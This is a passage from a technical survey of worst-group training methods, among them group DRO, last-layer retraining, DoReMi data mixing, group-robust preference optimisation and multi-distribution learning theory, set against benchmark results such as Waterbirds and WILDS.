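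So the network had already learned the features for the rare group, but its last layer weighted them badly. Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only the last layer of the trained network. They fit the new layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group, using a penalty that tends to remove irrelevant features. They repeat this ten times with different balanced subsets and average the results.

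DFR's worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are about as good as group DRO's in Liu and colleagues' comparison, except on MultiNLI, and DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the features and the final classifier on separate parts of the data and also reports results that compare favourably with group DRO and JTT.

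Fifty-six photographs are far too few to teach a network what a waterbird looks like, but they may be enough to teach it which of its existing features to rely on. The networks in the Waterbirds test had already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, which probably supplied many of the bird features. Pretraining is not the whole explanation, though, because Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained from scratch. Each input was an easy image stacked on top of a harder one, and the label depended on the harder one. When the easy image predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still classify the harder image accurately if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing. It could classify cars and trucks accurately only if the easy image did not match the label in a few training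 examples.

DFR can only reuse features the network has already learned, so it fails when the ones it needs are missing. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Broader benchmarks

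Waterbirds and CelebA are favourable tests for group DRO because every group in the test data also appears in training. Domain generalization instead tests on data from a new source, such as another hospital. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for this with seven image datasets and nine training methods. They held out one domain at a time (cartoons, for example), trained on the others and measured accuracy on the held-out domain. ERM averaged 67.0%, group DRO 65.5% and the best method 67.2%. They credit ERM's strong showing to larger networks, varied training images and careful tuning. DomainBed measures average accuracy on a new domain, so it is weak evidence of how well group DRO protects the groups it trained on.

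In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets from real applications, including tumour detection, wildlife cameras and satellite images. Group DRO beat ERM only on CivilComments, with a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% against 56.0%. It scored lower than ERM on the other nine, although some of those differences are within noise. CivilComments is also the only dataset that tests purely on groups seen in training. Two methods designed for other problems also gained about 10 points there, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which balanced the groups by drawing more examples from the minority ones.

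The largest comparison aimed specifically at worst groups is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They distinguish four ways in which training data can mislead a model about subgroups:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute such as the background predicts the label in training but not in testing.
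- Attribute imbalance: some attributes are much rarer than others.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others.
- Attribute generalization: some attributes never appear in training.

Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with class imbalance. It didn't help with attribute imbalance, but balancing the data for the earlier layers added 1.1 points there. For attributes absent from training, neither kind of balancing beat standard training (ERM). On NICO++, an image dataset where some groups have no training examples, retraining the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 23.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding therefore holds only for certain problems.

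### Choosing a model without group labels

Much of a method's benefit disappears if the developer uses average accuracy to tune its settings and decide when to stop training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, below ERM's 47.2%. Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, with group subsampling losing the least. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

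This can require only a small number of labels. JTT scored 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images, although it fell to 76.0% when they halved that set. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit by labeling a few hundred examples, but only if they know which groups to label.

Without any group labels, the best substitute so far for worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the worst class. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared ways of deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that averaged 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave an average gap of 15 points, and a gap of 31 points on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

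This works best when the neglected group belongs to a neglected class, like the blond men in CelebA. MultiNLI's three classes are equal in size, so class accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on its rare groups. When Yang and colleagues ran group DRO on MultiNLI with classes in place of groups, it scored 64.1%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 76.0% for group DRO with the real groups. On CelebA, the same substitution lowered group DRO's score from 89.0% to 68.3%. The scores with real groups are slightly inflated because the team used test results to pick those models, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 12 and 21 points.

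Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. In DomainBed, ERM's average accuracy ranged from 63.8% to 68.9% depending on the rule, a wider gap than the one between most methods under any single rule. Recent work still relies on group labels for this kind of choice. *ProME* (2026) trains without them but uses them in the validation set to select the final model.

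### What the other groups lose

A gain for a tiny group barely affects average accuracy, so a noticeable drop in the average means that accuracy fell on other groups. In Liu and colleagues' CelebA experiment, JTT raised accuracy on blond men by 34 points and lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%. If the test photographs follow the training proportions, 10,000 of them include about 85 blond men. JTT corrects about 29 errors on those men and adds about 790 errors on everyone else, while group DRO corrects about 35 and adds about 305. Whether either method is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error on the small group is than an error on the others.

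The trade-off varies a lot between datasets. The table compares ERM with group DRO in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, with group labels available. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Calibration error, ERM | Calibration error, group DRO |
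|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 80.9 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| MetaShift | 91.3 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.2 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| CelebA | 95.1 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 89.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| CivilComments | 85.4 | 81.8 | 63.7 | 70.6 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| MIMICNotes | 91.1 | 76.1 | 18.7 | 72.6 | 2.1 | 22.2 |

On MultiNLI and MetaShift (photographs of cats and dogs), worst-group accuracy improved with almost no loss in average accuracy. On MIMICNotes, the improvement came with many more false alarms. The task is to predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die, and deaths are rare in the data. ERM missed most of them. Group DRO caught far more, but only about 26% of the patients it flagged died, compared with 63% for ERM. It was no better at ranking patients by risk, placing a random patient who died above a random survivor 85.0% of the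 time, against 85.3% for ERM. The gain in worst-group accuracy therefore came from raising the predicted risk for everyone, and a developer could have achieved it by lowering ERM's alarm threshold.

All these datasets define groups partly by label, so giving a group extra weight distorts the model's probabilities, just as weighting examples by label does. A tenfold rise in calibration error would be a serious fault in a system that outputs probabilities. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative relation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision (the lowest share of correct predictions among the classes a model predicts). They warn against using worst-group accuracy as the only measure.

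The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can also narrow when both fall, so a developer who tracks only the gap can mistake a worse model for a better one. Learning from Failure, an earlier relative of JTT, trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples the biased model does poorly on. On MultiNLI, it narrowed the gap from 14.1 points to 8.1, but average accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7% and worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 63.6%. On MetaShift, average accuracy fell by 11.1 points and worst-group accuracy by 9.5.

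### Pretrained models and recent comparisons

Better pretraining can raise worst-group accuracy more than a robust objective does. Yang and colleagues pretrained one type of image network on different collections, then trained it on Waterbirds with ERM. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. Retraining the last layer on balanced data added 29 points for the network with the smallest pretraining set but only 5 for the one with the largest.

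On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, however, the same change in pretraining raised ERM's score only from 40.4% to 48.7%, and retraining the last layer still added 24 points. A network probably learns little about X-rays from everyday photographs. A network pretrained on 2.3 billion captioned images scored just 39.6% on Waterbirds, so a huge dataset is not enough on its own.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not overturned the earlier ranking. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) still describes balanced sampling as a simple and effective baseline. It also cites an argument that the effect of balancing depends on how well a pretrained model's internal representation separates the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts large models pretrained to make predictions from tables.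 Its method averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy across five benchmarks with estimated groups and 73.7% with true groups, compared with 71.8% for group DRO with true groups. The improvement is small, and the averages come from three runs each. On one task that moved the model to new data, the method did worse with estimated groups and recovered with true ones, so inferring the wrong groups remains a risk.

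*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compares ways of combining several models' predictions as the test data shift further from the training data. With no shift, a DRO objective scored slightly lower than ERM (77.5% against 78.5%). At the largest shift, DRO scored higher than ERM (69.9% against 67.1%), and the paper's own method scored 72.0%. Jo and colleagues found that most of the methods they compared lost a lot of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the smallest group changed. These papers mostly test a new method against its rivals, so they are weaker evidence about the overall ranking than a neutral benchmark. They do suggest that group DRO with true labels is still hard to beat by much.

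### When worst-group training beat balancing

Yang and colleagues tested group DRO, group reweighting and equal sampling from each group, all with group labels. Group DRO beat both balancing methods on three of the datasets: MultiNLI (76.0% against 72.3% for the better of the two), MIMIC-CXR (74.4% against 71.9%) and MIMICNotes (72.6% against 68.0%). At least one balancing method beat group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, NICO++ and ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds. The MIMICNotes result is weak evidence for worst-group training, because a loss function that only corrects for class imbalance scored higher, at 73.1%.

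MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR are also the only two datasets in the benchmark with attribute imbalance and none of the other three problems. Idrissi and colleagues offer an explanation for MultiNLI that may apply to both. Only about 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain one of the negation words that act as a shortcut, so a model has to learn other features to do well. Subsampling the groups removes this mild correlation by discarding 96% of the data, which cancels the benefit. Reweighting has a similar effect when training lasts only a few epochs. Group DRO, with its adjustable weights, retains more of the useful data. This explanation is a conjecture that fits two datasets, and nobody has tested it by varying the strength of a shortcut while holding everything else fixed.

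On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut works for most of the data. Balancing removes that shortcut, so group DRO has little left to add. Group DRO can even do worse when the developer can't do much tuning. With 16 random combinations of settings, it reached 78.6% on Waterbirds, while group reweighting reached 86.9%. Group DRO also has no advantage when the groups at deployment differ from those in training, as in most of WILDS, or when the developer has only class labels. With only class labels, it averaged 64.5% across Yang and colleagues' 12 datasets, while drawing equally from each class averaged 64.3%.

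## Worst-group objectives in language-model training

Unlike a large image classifier, a language model in pretraining does not come close to fitting its data perfectly, so group DRO still has loss to reduce. This loss varies greatly between kinds of text. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. *TANDEM* (2026), a paper on a method for choosing training mixtures, includes results for a 160-million-parameter model trained on seven sources of text. When the model was trained on a mixture from an earlier method, its perplexity ranged from 5.75 on the easiest source to 82.60 on the hardest, which corresponds to a log loss of 1.75 to 4.41 nats per token. Much of that difference is probably irreducible,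 since some text, such as computer code, is more predictable. The main worst-group methods for text prediction therefore use excess loss instead of raw loss.

In pretraining, a group is usually a topic or a domain, meaning a source of text such as Wikipedia or GitHub. In later stages of training, it may be a population of users or a type of task.

### Topic CVaR

Adding data can make a language model worse at the text its users care about. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, and its perplexity on new reviews was 32. When they kept the same reviews but added nine news sentences for every review sentence, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Adding a little news helped, but perplexity on reviews rose sharply once reviews made up less than 40% of the data.

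Applying CVaR to individual sentences made matters much worse. With α at 20%, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80, because the worst fifth of sentences can consist entirely of garbled ones. Oren and colleagues propose topic CVaR instead, which builds its tail from whole topics:

1. Sort the training sentences into ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together.
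2. For each topic, fit a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Its loss serves as an estimate of how hard the topic is.
3. During training, keep a running average of the main model's loss on each topic, minus the bigram model's loss.
4. Give the worst topic up to 1/α times its normal share of the objective, then the next worst, until the shares add up to 100%.

Suppose three topics make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the data and have excess losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With α at 20%, the first topic gets its maximum weight, which is five times its normal share, or 50%. The second topic gets the other 50%, and the third gets nothing. A bigram model is a crude baseline, but the method works as long as the baseline overestimates every topic's difficulty by about the same amount.

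With reviews at 10% of the data, topic CVaR reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, undoing about half of the damage from the added news. It performed nearly as well as a version that was given each sentence's source corpus. It also reduced perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the bigram baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict.

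With α set to 20%, this protection raised the perplexity of a model trained only on reviews by about 2 points. Training became unstable at smaller values of α, so Oren and colleagues used 20% even when reviews made up only 10% of the data. At that setting, a topic with 1% of the data can never make up more than 5% of the objective.

### How DoReMi chooses a training mixture

Group DRO can also choose the training data for a second, much larger model. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, tested this on the Pile, a text collection with 22 domains. DoReMi has three steps:

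1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters in the main experiment, on the collection's default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, but set the weights by how far the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's on each domain. Any token where the proxy does better counts as zero.
3. Average the weights over the whole run, draw a new dataset in those proportions, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

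Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the final model, which had 8 billion parameters. The new mixture raised the final model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 percentage points. The model needed 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that a model trained on the default mixture reached in 200,000.

The next table gives the loss in nats per token on held-out text. The average counts every domain equally.

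| Model | Worst domain | Average | Domains better than with the default mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
| 8 billion, DoReMi mixture from the 280-million proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1 billion, DoReMi mixture from a 1-billion proxy | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| The 1-billion proxy itself, trained with group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

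For the largest model, the loss on the worst domain fell by 0.25 nats and the average by 0.24. DoReMi improved the model on almost every domain but hardly changed how the loss was distributed among them. This is strong evidence that the data mixture matters, but only weak evidence that a worst-group objective can move error from one domain to another.

The chosen mixture gave more weight to some small domains, such as philosophy papers, which went from 0.27% of the data to 2.7%, but the largest increase went to general web pages, which went from 11% to 61%. Scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, yet the model still got better at predicting them. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, while the model learns things from text in between that help it in every domain. The mixture also depended on the proxy, and with one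 of 1 billion parameters the largest increase went to a different collection of web text.

The last row of the table is a poor result for group DRO. That proxy is the only model listed that was optimized directly for the worst domain, yet it did worse than ordinary training on every domain. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is multiplying losses by weights instead of drawing examples in new proportions. That would fit An and colleagues' finding that resampling works better than weighting losses when training uses small random batches.

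Another weak point is the reference model, whose loss, like other estimates of the best achievable loss, will be too high on any domain that its training data neglects. Xie and colleagues can partly correct for this by running DoReMi again with a reference model trained on the new mixture. On a second dataset, with eight domains, the first round did no better than giving each domain an equal share, but the second round matched a mixture that developers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

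### Attempts to reproduce or beat it

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared DoReMi and other methods with giving every domain an equal share. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books, code and other text. The table gives the average test perplexity with equal shares and how much two methods changed it, so negative numbers are improvements.

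| Domains | Equal shares | DoReMi | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | 36.0 | +5.30 | −0.34 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.22 | −0.44 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| CommonCrawl (web text), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.90 | −0.20 |
| All seven | 26.4 | +0.70 | −0.24 |

DoReMi beat equal shares in three of six cases, always by less than half a point, and did worse by more than five points in two. It also needed two extra training runs, while equal shares and Aioli needed none.

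Chen, Hu and colleagues trace this to an assumption in DoReMi's update rule that training on a domain lowers the loss on that domain alone. A model usually learns something about other domains too from text in one domain. Aioli measures these effects by training briefly on mixtures dominated by each domain in turn and recording how the loss on every domain changes. Across several methods, the more closely a method's assumptions matched the measured effects, the more it tended to improve on a mixture with equal shares of each domain, though the relation was only moderate.

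These results measure average perplexity, which DoReMi does not try to minimize, so they don't show whether it helped the worst domain. But they show that its gains on the Pile did not come from the method alone. The Pile's default mixture was chosen by rule of thumb, which may have left a lot of room for improvement.

DoReMi remains a standard point of comparison. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, treats it as a representative method, and *DataFlex* (2026) reimplements it, using models with 0.5 billion parameters to choose the mixture for a model with 1.5 billion. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that when the model sees each text only once, the loss on each domain is so noisy that the domain weights can swing widely. Finding a stable mixture may then require a large fraction of the training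 corpus.

Many newer methods choose the mixture by regression. *RegMix* (2024) trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and trains a large model on the mixture with the best prediction. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this in *Olmix* for Olmo 3, an open family of language models. They found that models with 1 million parameters, the size *RegMix* used, were too small to rank mixtures reliably. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with those of 1-billion-parameter models, compared with more than 0.89 for models with at least 15 million parameters.

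In a test with 64 domains, Olmix's mixtures improved performance on downstream tasks by about 12% over using each domain in proportion to its size. The best mixture matched the proportional baseline in a third as many training steps. However, Olmix minimizes the average loss over its tasks, so it can favor a mixture that does badly on one task if it does better on others. Because Olmix fits a separate formula for each task, a developer could instead pick the mixture with the best predicted result on the worst task.

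Olmix also limits how often training repeats the same text, which restricts how much any mixture can favour a tiny domain. Chen, Murray and colleagues cite evidence that up to four passes over the same text do little harm. If a developer has 1 million tokens on a rare subject and stops at four passes, that subject can make up at most 0.004% of a 100-billion-token run.

### Preference learning

After pretraining, developers often adjust a model using pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected one. The DPO loss is

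ln(1 + e^(−βh)),

where β is a positive constant. This is the logistic loss again, with βh as the margin. Training on the average of this loss favours the majority when different groups of people prefer different answers.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the DPO loss of the worst group. They add the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently. Their algorithm is close to the original group DRO. They prove that after T steps the worst-group loss is within order 1/√T of the best achievable if the loss is convex, as it is when only the last layer of a language model is trained.

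The first test of the method used simulated data with two groups. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each group by the inverse of its size did nearly as well as the robust method. The robust method had a larger advantage when the groups also differed in how hard their preferences were to learn, because fixed weights correct only for size.

To test the method on real opinions, they used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the one most people in the country chose, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared-error loss, because DPO tends to overfit. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst country than ordinary IPO, and the gap between the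 best and worst countries narrowed. The paper shows these gains in charts, but its main text doesn't give their size in numbers.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The countries with the worst results already had the worst results before preference training began, and the method gave them more weight, as intended. But the method compares raw losses, so it could give extra weight to a country whose opinions are harder to predict, with little benefit. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

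Later work varies what counts as a group. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses no named groups and protects against a range of possible shifts in people's preferences. *TPO* (2026) uses a hierarchy intended to cover different user populations and deployment environments. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares its method with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that learns a reward model for each subpopulation and trains for the worst-off one. The SharedRep-RLHF paper reports minority and majority scores separately as the minority's share changes, so readers can see any loss to the majority.

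Researchers have also applied CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that a reward model rates highly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version that maximizes the average reward of the worst fraction α of sampled responses. Because this tail consists of individual answers, the objective discourages very bad ones but doesn't control which users or subjects they affect. *RiskPO* (2025) applies a related objective to problems with checkable answers, giving extra weight to low-reward samples and leaving the highest-reward ones out of training.

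### Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

The clearest worst-group gains come from training on reasoning problems with checkable answers. A widely used method for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where the "group" is a set of answers the model generates to a single prompt. Training reinforces the answers that score above the set's average and discourages the others. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the prompt contributes nothing to training.

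*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows why this makes ordinary group DRO unreliable. The GRPO loss is zero on tasks the model always solves and on tasks it never solves, so it cannot be used to identify the worst task. Prompts that contribute nothing also distort the task weights. If two tasks each supply half the prompts, but 80% of the harder task's prompts and 20% of the easier task's contribute nothing, the harder task supplies only a fifth of the useful prompts.

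Their method sets the weights from the model's actual rewards and keeps sampling until the mix of useful prompts matches those weights. Focusing strictly on the worst task still worked badly, because nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst. Countdown, a number puzzle, got almost no weight after the first few steps. The method therefore also tracks how fast each task is improving and gives more weight to tasks that have stalled.

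The experiments used models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on sets of three and nine tasks that included logic puzzles, pattern recognition and mathematics. Accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO, while average accuracy stayed competitive. The gain over DAPO, which already replaces prompts that contribute nothing to training, was 6 points. This suggests that much of the gain over GRPO came from improving the supply of useful prompts, and that the task weights added less.

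*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines groups by difficulty instead of by task. The researchers sort problems by how often the model has recently found at least one right answer in eight attempts, and move a problem to another group as the model improves. In what they call a toy study on the MATH benchmark, single-attempt accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a version of group DRO based on problem classes, and 39.6% with their method. The class-based version concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while their method spread it over about 24.

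Their larger tests measured overall performance. Across models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts was 5 to 7 percentage points higher than with GRPO. A second method left the weights unchanged and generated more answers for problems where the training signal was noisy, with similar gains. In their analysis, the best number of answers is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a group with nine times the variance should get three times as many. All these scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate them.

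Grouping questions by difficulty requires no labels, but it doesn't protect a fixed set of questions, because a question leaves the hardest group once the model learns to solve it. Two questions on the same dangerous subject could also be in different groups. Panaganti and colleagues set their weights from the GRPO loss, which Ramesh, Ji and colleagues consider a misleading signal.

### From ordinary groups to rare questions

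Worst-group objectives can change where a language model's errors fall when the groups are large and the developer can measure progress on each one. Reviews made up 10% of the data in the hardest test of topic CVaR, and the smallest country supplied 12% of the survey questions. DoReMi's mixture lowered the loss on domains that made up as little as 0.27% of the Pile, but a domain of that size is 270 times as common as a type of query that occurs once in 100,000 queries.

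None of these studies measured a worst-group gain on rare safety-relevant questions. The closest work is *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which relates its approach to CVaR. One of its tests runs an automated attack on ten held-out prompts and counts the attack as successful if any of 1,000 sampled answers is bad enough. This is much stricter than measuring an average, but it tests what a model writes rather than whether it estimates a risk correctly.

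Perplexity would measure such estimates poorly even if a developer made dangerous subjects a separate domain. Most tokens in a text about toxins are ordinary words, and only a few state whether a procedure is dangerous. If one token in 500 carries that judgement and the model has an excess loss of 5 nats on it, the domain's average loss rises by only 0.01 nats. DoReMi's improvement on the worst domain was 25 times as large. A developer who wants a worst-group objective to protect these judgements would have to compute the loss on them alone.

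## Guarantees over many overlapping groups and what they cost

A worst-group objective can protect a rare kind of question only if the learner has enough examples of it. Learning theory gives fairly exact answers about how many are enough and how that number grows as a developer tries to protect more or smaller groups. Results on multi-distribution learning cover a modest number of groups that the learner can sample separately, while multicalibration covers millions of overlapping groups at once but gives each a weaker guarantee.

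### One predictor for many distributions

In multi-distribution learning, the learner can draw examples from each of k distributions, such as the patients of k hospitals. It has to find one predictor that does nearly as well as possible on the worst of them. If L_i(h) is the expected loss of predictor h on distribution i, the learned predictor's largest loss must be at most

(min over h of max over i of L_i(h)) + ε.

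This is the group DRO objective, measured on the distributions instead of the training examples. ε is how far the worst-group loss may exceed its lowest achievable value.

The number of examples needed depends on how rich the model class is. For yes-or-no predictors, the usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning a single distribution takes on the order of d/ε² examples. Drawing that many from each of k distributions takes dk/ε², but the best multi-distribution methods need only about

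(d + k)/ε².

With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.05, the three formulas give 400,000, 40 million and 440,000 samples. The formulas omit constants, so only the ratios mean much. By the third formula, protecting 100 groups requires about 10% more samples than protecting one.

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, began this line of work with the easier case in which some classifier in the class makes no errors on any group. Their procedure pools examples from all the groups equally and trains a classifier with an average error of at most ε/4. By the dilution bound, no more than half of the groups can then have an error above ε/2. The procedure tests the classifier on a small sample from each group, assigns it to the groups that pass, and repeats with the rest, so 100 groups take about seven rounds. If k is no larger than d, the total number of examples is about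 ln k times the number needed for a single group.

If all the groups must share one classifier, a majority vote of the classifiers from each round can fail, because later classifiers may be bad for groups dropped early. Blum and colleagues keep sampling from each group until at least 60% of the classifiers work well on it, and then take the vote. This raises the overhead to about (ln k)².

*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) removed the assumption that a perfect classifier exists, for classes with a finite number of predictors. As in group DRO, a learner updates the model while an adversary updates the weights on the groups. Each learner update uses one example from the adversary's current mixture of groups. Each adversary update requires the loss on all k groups, and so k examples, but the same k examples can be reused for k updates in a row. Each step therefore uses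 about two examples on average, which is why the number of groups adds to the total number of examples instead of multiplying it.

For infinite classes, the known methods still needed up to dk/ε or d/ε⁴ extra examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) posed the gap as an open problem, and two papers closed it within months. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reached (d + k)/ε², which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Peng's concurrent paper, *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023), came within a slightly larger factor of that bound.

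These methods produce a randomized predictor, which picks one of several models for each query. Zhang and colleagues prove that requiring a single fixed model from the class can raise the number of samples needed back to dk/ε². A majority vote is also deterministic, but Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao guarantee only that its worst-group error is at most about twice the best achievable. If the best achievable error is 10%, the vote could be wrong about 20% of the time on some group.

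### Asking for more data from the failing group

The reduction in sample size depends on sampling on demand, which means choosing which group to draw the next examples from after seeing how the model is doing. A learner that fixes its sample sizes in advance has to draw as many examples from each group as it would need if that group were the hardest.

An example adapted from *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows how much the number of rounds matters. Suppose one group out of 100 takes 10,000 examples to learn, ten take 1,000 each and the other 89 take 100 each, but nobody knows which is which. A learner with three rounds can draw 100 examples from every group, then 1,000 from each of the 11 it has not yet learned, then 10,000 from the last one, for a total of 31,000. With two rounds it has to skip one of these steps and needs at least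 110,000 examples, and with one round it needs a million.

So a few rounds of data collection can capture most of the benefit, at least when a perfect classifier exists. Without one, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao show that roughly √k rounds are enough to reach the optimal total sample size. A developer who can pay experts to write more questions on a weak subject can collect data in rounds, but a hospital with a fixed archive of scans can't.

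Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also tested their method on fixed datasets, where it samples more often from groups with high losses instead of giving those groups' losses more weight, as group DRO does. With standard training settings, its worst-group accuracy was 86.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 76.9% and 41.7% for group DRO. The researchers conclude that group DRO needs strong regularization because it reweights losses. But the evidence is mixed, since their method scored 43.1% on MultiNLI with early stopping while group DRO scored 77.7%, and Idrissi and colleagues' resampling with fixed proportions did need regularization.

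### The price of checking each group

A more recent result suggests that the k/ε² term for extra groups is hard to reduce. Suppose every label is wrong with some probability safely below one half, and the same classifier is best for every group. Learning a single distribution then takes only about d/ε examples instead of d/ε². *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) proves that the number of examples needed for extra groups doesn't fall in the same way. The learner in effect has to test a shared classifier on each group to be sure it is good enough there. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, examples.

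With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, learning the classifier takes about 100,000 examples and checking it on every group takes about a million. The learner can avoid the checks only by learning each group separately, which here would take about ten times as many examples. Matching each group's own lowest possible error, which is close to minimizing the worst excess loss, can be harder still, because that error isn't known in advance. Hanashiro and colleagues show that this adds at least on the order of k√d/ε examples.

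This sets a practical minimum on group size. On the 56 training images in Waterbirds' smallest group, a measured error rate of 25% would have a standard error of about six percentage points. The theory also assumes that the learner can sample each group directly. If the learner can only draw from the general stream of queries, collecting 10,000 examples of a type that makes up one in 100,000 queries takes a billion draws.

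### Multicalibration

Collecting a separate sample for every group is impractical when there are millions of groups. But if all the groups are subsets of one population, a single example can count toward every group it belongs to, as it does in multicalibration.

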